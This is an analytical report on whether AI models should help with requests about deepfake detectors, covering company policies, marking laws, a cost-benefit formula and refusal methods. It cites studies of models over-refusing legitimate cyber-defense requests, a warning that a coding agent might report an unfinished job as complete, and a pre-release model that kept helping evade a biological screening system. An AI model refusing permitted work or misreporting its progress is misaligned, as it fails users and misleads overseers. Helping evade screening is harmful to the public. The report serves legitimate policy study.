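Mowshowitz also criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach the model little about difficult cases. Requests about detectors are a good example of the difficult cases that are missing. A rule against helping someone who admits to fraud is easy to illustrate, but a sensible forger won't admit it, so the model can't rely on a confession to distinguish a forger from the bank's engineer.

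A published rule also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI warns that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. The Model Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the October reorganization. The September 2025 revision replaced the earlier refusal style with safe completion, so a partial answer about a detector's weakness now fits OpenAI's general approach better than a refusal. A test of how ChatGPT handled such questions in early 2025 would be a poor guide to how it handles them today.

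### Other companies' rules

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, and identified particular complications for security researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their policies, so some details of the comparison are out of date, but a researcher who uses several models still has to check each company's terms.

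Google's policy addressed research more directly than Anthropic's section on disinformation does. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned impersonating someone, or passing off generated content as solely human-made, in order to deceive. But it let Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. A team building a detector could cite that clause, but Google could still refuse an exception.

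The clause about passing off generated content comes close to a rule on removing provenance marks. Stripping a watermark and presenting the picture as a photograph would violate the clause, but a researcher could strip the watermark to test its durability without violating it, provided they disclosed the removal.

Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4, a downloadable model, prohibited impersonating someone without consent or legal authority, presenting the model's output as human-made, and removing its safety measures. But Meta is unlikely to notice a violation on somebody's own computer, so the policy works more as a condition of the license than as a safeguard.

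xAI's policy from January 2025 allowed people to circumvent its safeguards only with the company's blessing, for instance as members of an official testing team. That concerned attacks on xAI's own models and didn't settle whether Grok could help test somebody else's detector.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, prohibits deceptive impersonation and has offered a public tool that estimates whether a recording was made with its software. Forgers can use a public detector as easily as journalists can. Despite that risk, California has passed a law requiring the largest providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to offer one.

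### Which laws require marks and detection tools

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January 1. It covers companies whose generators are publicly available in California and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must place a hidden provenance mark in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer users a visible one. The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable.

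These companies must also give the public a free tool for checking whether their own system made or altered a file. The tool does not have to detect content made with a rival's generator or with a model running on a user's own laptop. Recognizing a company's own content is much easier than general deepfake detection, because the tool can search for a mark that the company put in the file.

The Act makes marks harder to remove but does not make removal an offense for ordinary users. Providers must make the hidden mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. If they license a generator to another company, the license must require that company to keep the marking function, and the provider must withdraw the license within 96 hours of learning that the function has been disabled. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must not knowingly strip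 provenance data that meets widely used standards, to the extent technically feasible. This rule addresses the problem NIST raised about platforms removing metadata, but it does not cover a forger who removes a mark before uploading the file.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form and to make the output detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The exemption should therefore cover a tool that corrects the color of a genuine photograph, but not one that generates a new face.

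Article 50 also requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose their deepfakes, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act defines deepfakes to include realistic fabrications of places and events as well as people. Unlike California's law, Article 50 doesn't expressly require providers to offer the public a free detection tool.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on an earlier deadline of December 2, 2026. The extension applied only to the marking duty, and only for existing generators.

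China goes further on the removal of labels. Its labeling measures, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. If a chatbot wrote a program for stripping labels from fakes, its developer might count as having supplied such a tool. The word "maliciously" suggests that the ban isn't aimed at a researcher testing whether a label survives compression, but the measures don't set out a detailed exception for research.

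None of these laws requires a developer to refuse questions about why a detector failed, or to answer them. They regulate the generator's output and the labels attached to it. A model that only writes code for a bank's detector produces no synthetic photographs to mark. Fraud laws still apply to the person who uses a forgery, and may apply to someone who knowingly helps.

### The requests compared

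The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in force in December 2026 apply to particular requests. "Unaddressed" means no clause clearly covers the request, so the answer depends on the model's training and judgment. Every row assumes the user has revealed no plan to commit fraud, since both companies bar help with fraud.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a detector | Allowed | Allowed, but law enforcement use needs approval |
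| Train a detector on the model's labels or explanations | Barred without authorization, if read literally | Allowed unless the detector is meant to replace an OpenAI model or service |
| Attack a detector that the user owns or has permission to test | Allowed by the rules on computer systems | Unaddressed, but nothing clearly bars it |
| Attack another company's live detector without permission | Barred | Barred if it breaches the system; otherwise depends on the meaning of "unsolicited safety testing" |
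| Make a labeled deepfake of a real person for a private test | Unclear, with no research exemption | Allowed with the person's consent; unclear without it |
| Explain why a picture looks fake | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Explain why a particular detector missed a fake | Unaddressed; the constitution calls for weighing benefit against harm | Unaddressed; the 2025 Model Spec favored neutral facts over strategic detail |
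| Remove a provenance mark to test how well it survives | Unaddressed | Unaddressed for other companies' marks; OpenAI's own may count as safeguards |
| Remove a provenance mark to pass a fake off as real | Barred as deception | Barred as deception |

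## Who gains more from the same answer, the defender or the evader?

Who gains more depends mostly on how specific the answer is. A general explanation of why detectors fail adds little to what a forger can already read, so it can be worth giving even if one in six askers is a forger. But a diagnosis of one bank's detector may be worth withholding even if only a few percent of askers are forgers. A short formula shows why, although most of its inputs are guesses.

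### The break-even share

Suppose everyone who sends a particular request is either a defender or an evader, and let *p* be the share who are evaders. Let *b* be the benefit when a defender succeeds and *h* the harm when an evader succeeds, measured in the same units. Let *d* be the chance that the model's answer turns a defender's failure into a success, and *e* the same chance for an evader. Someone who would have succeeded without the answer adds nothing to *d* or *e*, so *d* measures defender uplift and *e* measures evasion uplift.

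The expected benefit per asker is (1 − *p*)*bd*, and the expected harm is *phe*. Helping is worthwhile while the benefit is larger, which means while

*p* < *bd* / (*bd* + *he*).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. All the values in this table are invented.

| Answer | *b* | *d* | *h* | *e* | Break-even share of evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.05 | 17% |
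| Tailored diagnosis that adds only to evasion uplift | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Tailored diagnosis that helps both sides more | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.5 | 7% |
| The same diagnosis, when a repair is worth ten times as much | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.5 | 44% |

In the first row, an evader's success does 20 times as much harm as a defender's success does good, but the answer changes the outcome for only one evader in 20. Raising *e* to 0.5 cuts the break-even share from 17% to 2%. A good diagnosis would normally help the defender too, as in the third row, but *d* is a probability and can't exceed 1. With *b* at 1 and *h* at 20, the break-even share for the diagnosis therefore can't rise above 9%.

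A model can also choose between the general explanation and the diagnosis in the third row. Compared with the explanation, the diagnosis adds 0.6 units of benefit per defender and 9 units of harm per evader, so it is the better answer only if fewer than about 6% of askers are evaders.

Many people who ask are neither defenders nor evaders. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 900 are merely curious, 80 are defenders and 20 are evaders. Evaders are 2% of the total but 20% of the defenders and evaders combined. That 20% is above the break-even share for the general explanation, but even a tiny benefit to each curious person would make the explanation worthwhile. For the diagnosis in the third row to be worthwhile, each curious person would have to gain about 0.15 units, which is a lot for satisfied curiosity.

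### A thousand people send the same message

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes an informal version of this calculation. Claude is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to "all the people plausibly sending this message". Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

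The constitution's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of the thousand are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Claude should hesitate more over a request for detailed instructions for making such gases. That wording probably raises both *p* and *e*, because more people with bad intentions would use it and the answer would be easier to act on.

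Anthropic also says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It says Claude can help with other tasks even if most people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Most questions about detectors fall between these extremes. With *b* at 1, *d* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, an evader's success would have to be about 400 times as harmful as a defender's success is beneficial for the break-even share to be one in 1,000, and about 400,000 times as harmful for it to be one in a million. At the other end, a general explanation is worth giving to a group made up mostly of evaders only if *h* is below 4.

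If 1,000 people each upload a synthetic portrait and ask why a particular detector missed it, and 50 of them are evaders, the diagnosis in the third row does 760 units of good and 500 of harm. If 100 are evaders, it does 720 units of good and 1,000 of harm. This exercise can't show which share of evaders is closer to the truth. A company could estimate the share from accounts it later closed for fraud, but that would count every undetected forger as a defender.

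The formula omits several considerations in the constitution that favor helping. The constitution generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that another person freely chooses to do with Claude's help, and it counts Claude as less responsible if the user lied. Claude also doesn't have to act as the last line of defense, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. But Anthropic also says that giving the gas instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere, so a low *e* isn't always enough to justify an answer.

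### How much the answer adds for an evader

Public research lowers *e* for experts more than for novices. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. They argued that publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, because the most skilled attackers could work it out themselves and the least skilled can't use the paper.

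A capable AI model lets novices join this middle group by doing technical work they couldn't do alone. An attack already being public is therefore weak evidence that help with it is harmless, at least if the help includes working code. An explanation in words adds less. In the Hanyang experiment, a critique of the picture added little to a plain request for a better picture.

Novices can also buy tools. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports a demonstration by Eric Huber, a cybersecurity expert at TD Bank, at a security conference in 2026. Huber said that tools for defeating banks' identity checks are already cheap, widely available and in use. Sellers on the messaging app Telegram also offer courses. A forger who can buy tools and training needs a chatbot less.

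It is less clear how well the tools work. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed on criminal forums and social media up to April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and most were intended for entertainment or creative work. The review also covered eight tools that replace a phone's live camera feed with other video, and judged most of them limited against modern identity checks. The face-swapping findings came from the tools' documentation rather than tests, and the tools have had more than a year to improve. But if the tools a novice can buy still fall short of passing a good identity check, expert advice from a model would be most valuable in closing that gap.

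Evaders can often test a fake on the detector itself. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) points out that if anyone can submit files without limit, a detector that is 99.9% accurate will on average fail after about 1,000 variations of the same fake. That calculation treats each variation as an independent attempt, which overstates the attacker's chances because near-copies of a picture tend to get similar scores. On the same assumption, ten attempts would give an attacker only a 1% chance of success. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also expects the best evasion methods to beat current detectors because the attacker can observe the detector.

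A model's explanation is less valuable to a forger who can test a detector without limit, because the forger can find out by trial what works. If a bank locks out an applicant after three failures, the forger can't do this, and a correct diagnosis could replace hundreds of attempts. So *e* may be highest for the best-guarded detectors.

### What a defender can do with the answer

A bank can protect all its customers by improving one detector, without asking them to install anything, which is a reason to set *b* high. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the case for disclosure is stronger when an organization can apply a fix centrally, without persuading many people to change what they do.

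But *d* may be low. The diagnosis has to be right, the repair has to work on more than the attack that prompted it, and the bank has to deploy it while forgers are still using that method. If each has a 60% chance, *d* is only about 0.2. The second condition is hard to meet, since adversarial training often gives little protection against unfamiliar attacks.

Some defenders would have found the weakness anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe note that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are among the most likely to make a relevant discovery on their own. A newsroom with no such staff gains more from the model's answer. It usually can't repair the detector it uses, but it can learn when to distrust the result.

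A forger's gains can spread too, sometimes through people who mean no harm. In a hypothetical example from Leibowicz and colleagues, a researcher publishes a way to defeat detectors, and a student who wants to make funny videos builds it into a free video editor. A propagandist and a school bully can then use the editor. The student would look harmless in the thousand-users exercise, but helping the student finish the editor could do more damage than helping the bully directly. The harm in the formula therefore has to include what other people do with anything the user publishes.

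### How bad is a successful evasion?

The harm from fraud is mostly financial, but the amounts vary widely. In the Dutch selfie case, the court ordered repayment of a little over €13,000. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that thieves using AI impersonation took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. The second figure is several thousand times the first, so the value chosen for *h* can matter far more than any realistic change in *d*. But *h* should include only harm that a working detector would have prevented, and it's doubtful that the largest thefts qualify.

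Sexual deepfakes do harm even when nobody believes them. Labeling such an image as synthetic doesn't undo the humiliation, so it makes little difference to the victim if someone evades a detector that only adds labels. It matters much more if the detector would have blocked the upload, and even a short time online may be enough for the evader. Leibowicz and colleagues give the example of a bully who doesn't mind if a platform eventually removes the fake, as long as it stays up for a few hours.

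An election deepfake can affect millions of people, and a country can't easily rerun the vote. But a fake that important gets the closest examination. Leibowicz and colleagues expect leading forensic experts to handle such cases, using tools that may be customized and that forgers have had little chance to study. Fooling an automated detector might therefore gain a forger only a few hours, which matters much more the day before a vote than a month before it.

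A single value of *h* hides these differences. If one evader in 100 would use an answer to cause 1,000 units of harm and the other 99 would cause 10 each, the average is about 20, and one person causes about half of the total. A developer who can block the worst use separately, for example by refusing to work on sexual images, can be more generous with other requests.

### The case for restraint

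The debate about disclosure in AI took shape in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who released similar models borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said attackers would build their own models anyway, defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it, and secrecy is poor protection.

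Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on how easy it is to fix the weakness. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the repair to users. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits that no update can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would make up the difference. Grover's developers used a detector to filter articles from the 2019 fake-news generator and found that those that got through were harder to detect. The detector regained its accuracy only after training on many of them. Even an accurate detector may be impractical, because catching cloned voices could require it to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant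 fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

Disclosing a weakness in a deepfake detector helps defenders less than disclosing an ordinary software flaw, because a repair seldom removes the whole weakness and the next generator may bring it back. It still helps them more than disclosing how a cloned voice fools people on the telephone, because the detector's owner can replace the program, while a social habit is harder to change.

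Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same result. They thought researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If each company assumes that a forger could get the answer from a rival, they will all set *e* close to zero and answer. A company can reasonably subtract what a forger could learn from a published paper, because the paper stays available whatever the companies decide, but not what the forger could get from another company's chatbot.

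A private answer also lacks one of the main benefits of publication, which is that detector owners, and not only forgers, learn about the attack. When a model explains a weakness to a forger, nobody else finds out. But the answer reaches only one person, and the company can monitor that person's account and stop helping.

### The case for openness

Secrecy has drawbacks for defenders, and it doesn't make a detector good. Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people from the media, technology companies and civil society. Their starting point was that detectors become easier to evade as more people get access to them, but they warned that with too little sharing, fewer researchers would work on detection and most defenders would miss the latest improvements.

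With open access, outsiders can test a detector on real files. Leibowicz and colleagues cite a 2020 contest funded by Facebook. The entry that ranked first on Facebook's own videos was about 83% accurate on them, but it was only about 57% accurate on videos from real users and ranked 905th.

Restrictions also affect some defenders more than others. Leibowicz and colleagues worried that journalists and civil society groups in poorer countries would be left with little access if nobody funded organizations to vet them. Allowing useful answers only for established companies would have the same effect and exclude many of the people for whom *d* is highest.

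Skilled forgers can also use open models if a commercial model refuses to help. Rescorla therefore recommends focusing on the consequences of misuse. If that is right, a strict refusal policy burdens every honest user of a commercial model but stops only the less skilled forgers.

Stopping less skilled evaders may still be worthwhile. Leibowicz and colleagues concede that withholding a trained detector wouldn't stop an intelligence agency, but argue that it could keep evasion tools away from propagandists and bullies, who may be far more numerous. They also note that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of secrecy. They find no single best policy and suggest a compromise in which a few trusted organizations get the strongest detectors and weaker versions are available more widely, with monitoring and query limits.

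The World Economic Forum made a similar compromise in its review, publishing its general findings about criminal tools but withholding the sellers' names, how it found the tools, and the steps for using them. A bank can still learn from the review which weaknesses to look for.

The case for openness is stronger than the case against it for general explanations, because they are already public and small newsrooms need them. It is weaker for a private diagnosis of a working detector, because outsiders can't check the diagnosis, other defenders don't learn from it, and the one person who receives it may be a forger.

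### Do real offenders evade detectors?

Many offenders don't need to evade detectors, because they deceive people who aren't using one. US prosecutors have charged three people over a scheme that took nearly $130 million from companies by using AI to impersonate executives, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that the scheme used deepfake voices and video and also involved impersonating lawyers. The accused were awaiting extradition in November, and no court had tried the case.

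Rescorla cites smaller frauds of the same kind. A mother paid $15,000 after a deepfake of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman transferred several million francs to someone who had cloned his business partner's voice. People commonly rely on a face or voice to identify a caller, and the fraudster presses them to act before they can check. A better detector would have helped only if it had been running during the call.

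Offenders are more likely to encounter a detector in online identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC checks. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* investigation of 22 public Telegram channels and groups. Sellers there promised to get buyers past the checks at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the Spanish bank BBVA and the British financial company Revolut. All three companies said they knew about such attempts.

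The OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes another seller, who offers a tool that changes a person's face and voice in real time. AI wrote the entry's summary, so it deserves some caution. Both accounts are good evidence that offenders want to get past identity checks, but sellers' promises don't reliably show that their products work. Biometric Update adds that success rates are hard to judge, because an institution may not notice a successful bypass or may report it much later.

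The available statistics have the same gap. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites a figure from Entrust, an identity-verification company, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. The rise could come from more attempts, better detectors or both, and the figure doesn't count deepfakes that went undetected.

CyberSec24 says that some offenders replay real photographs or videos stolen from the person they are impersonating. A deepfake detector has nothing to find in such a recording, so the bank has to notice that it isn't coming from a live camera. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports that another vendor, Socure, also found offenders using genuine identities to get past traditional checks. If a bank improves its deepfake detector, some forgers may switch to stolen recordings, which would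 reduce the benefit.

Deepfakes may also be only a small part of an evader's work. The man arrested in Spain allegedly used forged documents and altered photographs as well as face-swapping software. He also had more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities, according to SC Media. An AI model's advice about a detector would have helped with only one part of this.

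This evidence suggests that detector evasion causes a fairly small share of the total harm from deepfakes. It probably also means that few forgers ask AI models about detectors, which lowers *p*. But we can infer much less from it about *e*, because a forger who never encounters a detector has no reason to ask why one flagged or missed a picture. The forgers who do ask are likely to be those a detector is hindering, and a correct diagnosis would help them most.

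## By what method could a model tell which requests to refuse?

The break-even formula requires an estimate of how many askers are evaders, but a model usually sees only one message and can't tell who wrote it. Its developer can have it decide based on the wording of the request, the user's stated purpose, or the technical task the answer would accomplish. The developer can also train the model to leave out the riskiest details, or reserve fuller answers for people whose identity the developer has checked.

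Most of the evidence on these methods comes from cybersecurity, and some comes from biology. Kim and colleagues reported refusals of requests about detectors but didn't count them, and none of the studies below set out to test such requests. The comparison between detectors and cybersecurity doesn't hold in several places.

### Banned words and topics

The simplest rule is to refuse any request that contains certain words or is about a certain topic. A filter can apply the rule before the model reads the message, and users can learn what to expect. But defenders often need the same words as attackers, and attackers can avoid those words.

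In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. They analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rates were 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

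The models refused 30.5% of requests containing a word like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but judging from the percentages, they seem to have split the whole collection by whether a listed word appeared, rather than comparing the same request with and without the word. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the students were asking for.

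The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed word and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had another cause. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals with an AUC of only 0.57 from the listed words and any claims of authorization, but 0.83 from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. The models seem to have learned to avoid whatever resembled harmful material, so deleting a few words from a banned list wouldn't have fixed the problem. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but none about reading logs.

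These rates may overstate outright refusals, because the researchers also counted vague answers that avoided useful detail. The study also measured only the models' false positives. It included no attackers, so it did not measure how much misuse the models would have stopped, and a model that answered everything would have had a perfect score.

A model could easily refuse a bank's fraud team too. A person can reword a refused question, but a coding agent testing the team's detector overnight may stop. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might even report the unfinished job as complete.

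A list of flagged words would probably catch fewer attackers on deepfake detectors than it does in cybersecurity. Someone who wants to break into a server usually has to describe a technical task, but a forger can just ask for a better portrait. Banning a whole topic makes more sense where honest requests are rare and the output makes the purpose clear, as with sexual deepfakes of real people.

### Stated purpose

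A model could instead give more help to users who explain why they are asking. In the student competition, explaining seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, such as those saying the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests to remove the mention of authorization, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

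They suggest that the claim may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned from training that attackers often pose as security researchers. Some of the fall may also come from asking again, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of authorization, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

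Newer models may handle such claims better, but they still can't tell an engineer from a forger by a claim that either could easily make. If models complied more often with requests that included the claim, forgers would learn to include it.

An admission of bad intent is more informative, because few people would make one falsely. OpenAI's rule against helping after such an admission stops only careless offenders, but they may be worth stopping, since the Dutch and Spanish fraud suspects both gave themselves away.

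Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, illustrate how much a model's decision can depend on how a user introduces a request. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the activity logs, and gave each model the task twice with different introductions. All three refused with one introduction and complied with the other. An attacker who was refused could have changed the introduction and tried again.

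Some evidence of a user's purpose is harder to fake than a stated reason. A user who uploads a detector's training code, its error reports and thousands of labeled selfies is more likely to work on that detector than someone who uploads one portrait. This evidence is stronger for a private detector than for an open-source one, whose code anyone can download.

### Technical content

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose that developers judge a request by what the answer would let someone do, rather than by the user's stated purpose. Security experts wrote and labeled requests ranging from harmless to plainly malicious. The team then looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but deserved different decisions, and revised its criteria until they distinguished the requests in each pair. The final criteria cover five dimensions.

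The table adapts those dimensions to deepfake detectors. The definitions follow the cybersecurity framework, but the examples are new.

| Dimension | What it measures | Detector request with a low rating | Detector request with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's total work the answer would do | Explain in general why compression hurts detectors | Write a finished program that gets any picture past a given detector |
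| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user meant to attack | Attack a student's practice detector | Attack a detector that blocks sexual deepfakes |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer contains | Count a detector's mistakes | Design an attack that works on detectors it wasn't built on |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's defenses | Make one portrait look more natural | Find a shortcut in the training data that distorts every verdict |
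| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people make such a request | Get a picture past a named bank's selfie check | Fix a crash in a detector's training code |

Offensive action contribution has four levels, from almost none to nearly full automation. The level depends on how much work is left for the attacker, not on the number of steps. In security, scanning a program for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing code to exploit the flaws contributes more, and finding victims and running the code on them nearly completes the attack. If an answer could serve several attacks, the developer should use the highest plausible contribution.

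Applying this to detectors requires deciding whether the attack is evading the detector or committing the whole fraud. A correct diagnosis of a bank's detector might give a forger most of what is needed to evade it but only a little of what is needed for the fraud, which also takes a stolen identity and a way to move the money. Treating evasion as the attack seems safer when the forger can buy the other parts.

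Offensive risk has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The level depends on how far the harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, and whether anyone would notice it in time. The last factor weighs against helping with evasion, because a bank may never learn which fakes its detector missed. But users often don't say what a detector protects. If a user asks how to attack a research model, the same attack could also fool a bank's detector that uses that model or a similar one.

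Technical complexity ranges from work a beginner could do to work that takes ten or more years of experience. It can count for or against answering, since expert help adds most for an unskilled attacker but also for a defender without specialists. The comparison with security is weakest on this factor. In the Hanyang experiment, the plain request for a better picture that worked took no expertise to write, and the reply was just a picture. Since the image editor supplies the skill, a developer would do better to measure how much the edits lower detection rates than to judge how expert the answer sounds.

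A request's defensive benefit can range from negligible to essential, depending partly on how many kinds of attack the defense would stop. Even a request for an attack can rate well, because defenders need to test their own systems. For detectors, attack code that tests whether a new defense holds up should rate higher than code an engineer wants only as training data, which should rate fairly low because adversarial training has worked poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

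Experts found it especially hard to agree on how often honest people make a given request, because they relied on experience from different workplaces. Linder and colleagues recommend using real data instead, which an AI company could get by counting requests. They treat rarity as only a weak sign of bad intent. Rarity would be an even weaker sign for requests about detectors, because few people work on detectors and almost all of these people's technical requests would look unusual.

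A developer combines the ratings into a rule. The strictest example in the framework allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. More flexible rules use all five dimensions and can distinguish between requests that look nearly identical, such as how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer and how to do it on a certain brand of network equipment. The experts rated the network version as riskier, more complex and less common among honest users.

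The strict rule wouldn't work for an image editor, which would have to refuse almost all its customers because retouching a portrait has no defensive benefit. A rule of this kind needs an earlier step that picks out security-related requests, and that step would miss a forger's request for a better portrait because it doesn't look security-related.

Linder and colleagues support the framework with expert judgment and worked examples, not with a measured drop in wrong decisions. They don't offer an automatic way to rate requests, and their experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience one task required. A developer would also need a separate rule for users who admit to planning a fraud, because the framework deliberately ignores users' stated purposes.

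### Safe completion

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier model o3 had learned either to answer or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI show the weakness of that approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

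The new training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a sensitive request together with the written safety rules for that topic, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without the rules, so that it learns to apply them from memory. The new model learns to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal with an explanation and alternatives.

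In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and two other models score them. One gives a safety score *s* and the other a helpfulness score *h*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

The model earns no reward for a useful but clearly dangerous answer and very little for a safe but useless one. Good advice about alternatives counts as helpful, so the model can still earn a reward when it can't do what the user asked. This table applies the formula to the lighting example, with invented scores.

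| Reply to the engineer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the trace that the detector relies on | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Suggests ways to test for overreliance on one trace | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training on these scores would push the model toward the general advice. But if the safety scorer gave the full diagnosis more than 0.57, the diagnosis would earn the highest reward. The formula therefore doesn't settle the hard question of how dangerous the diagnosis is.

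OpenAI changed its rules at the same time. Its models used to refuse requests that seemed to seek advice for wrongdoing, but the new rules treat an answer as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. Yuan and colleagues list troubleshooting as one kind of help that can do this. Explaining why a detector missed a fake is a form of troubleshooting, so a strict scorer might mark the explanation down even when the user owns the detector.

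In its best-controlled test, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT use. The model with safe-completion training was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The two models were about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious requests, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behavior, the category that would include most fraud.

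Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where their average score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, so replacing refusals with safety advice would raise the average even if users got nothing they had asked for.

OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to requests about illicit behavior, without showing them its rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, the other model's 30% of the time, and the two tied in the remaining cases.

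The differences between products were larger. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones, but the models differed in many ways besides safety training. On 620 requests related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

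OpenAI still uses safe completion in training its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI trained it to be stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safe completion by agents separately. This matters for detectors because an agent could carry out an attack that a chatbot would only describe.

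Partial help can fail when a method works on both harmful and harmless material. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model, with some safeguards switched off, that sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one but kept helping to evade a biological screening system. OpenAI corrected this fault before release. Safe-completion training may not have caused it, but a model that demonstrated detector evasion on a picture of an imaginary person would make the same mistake, because a forger could repeat the method on a real face.

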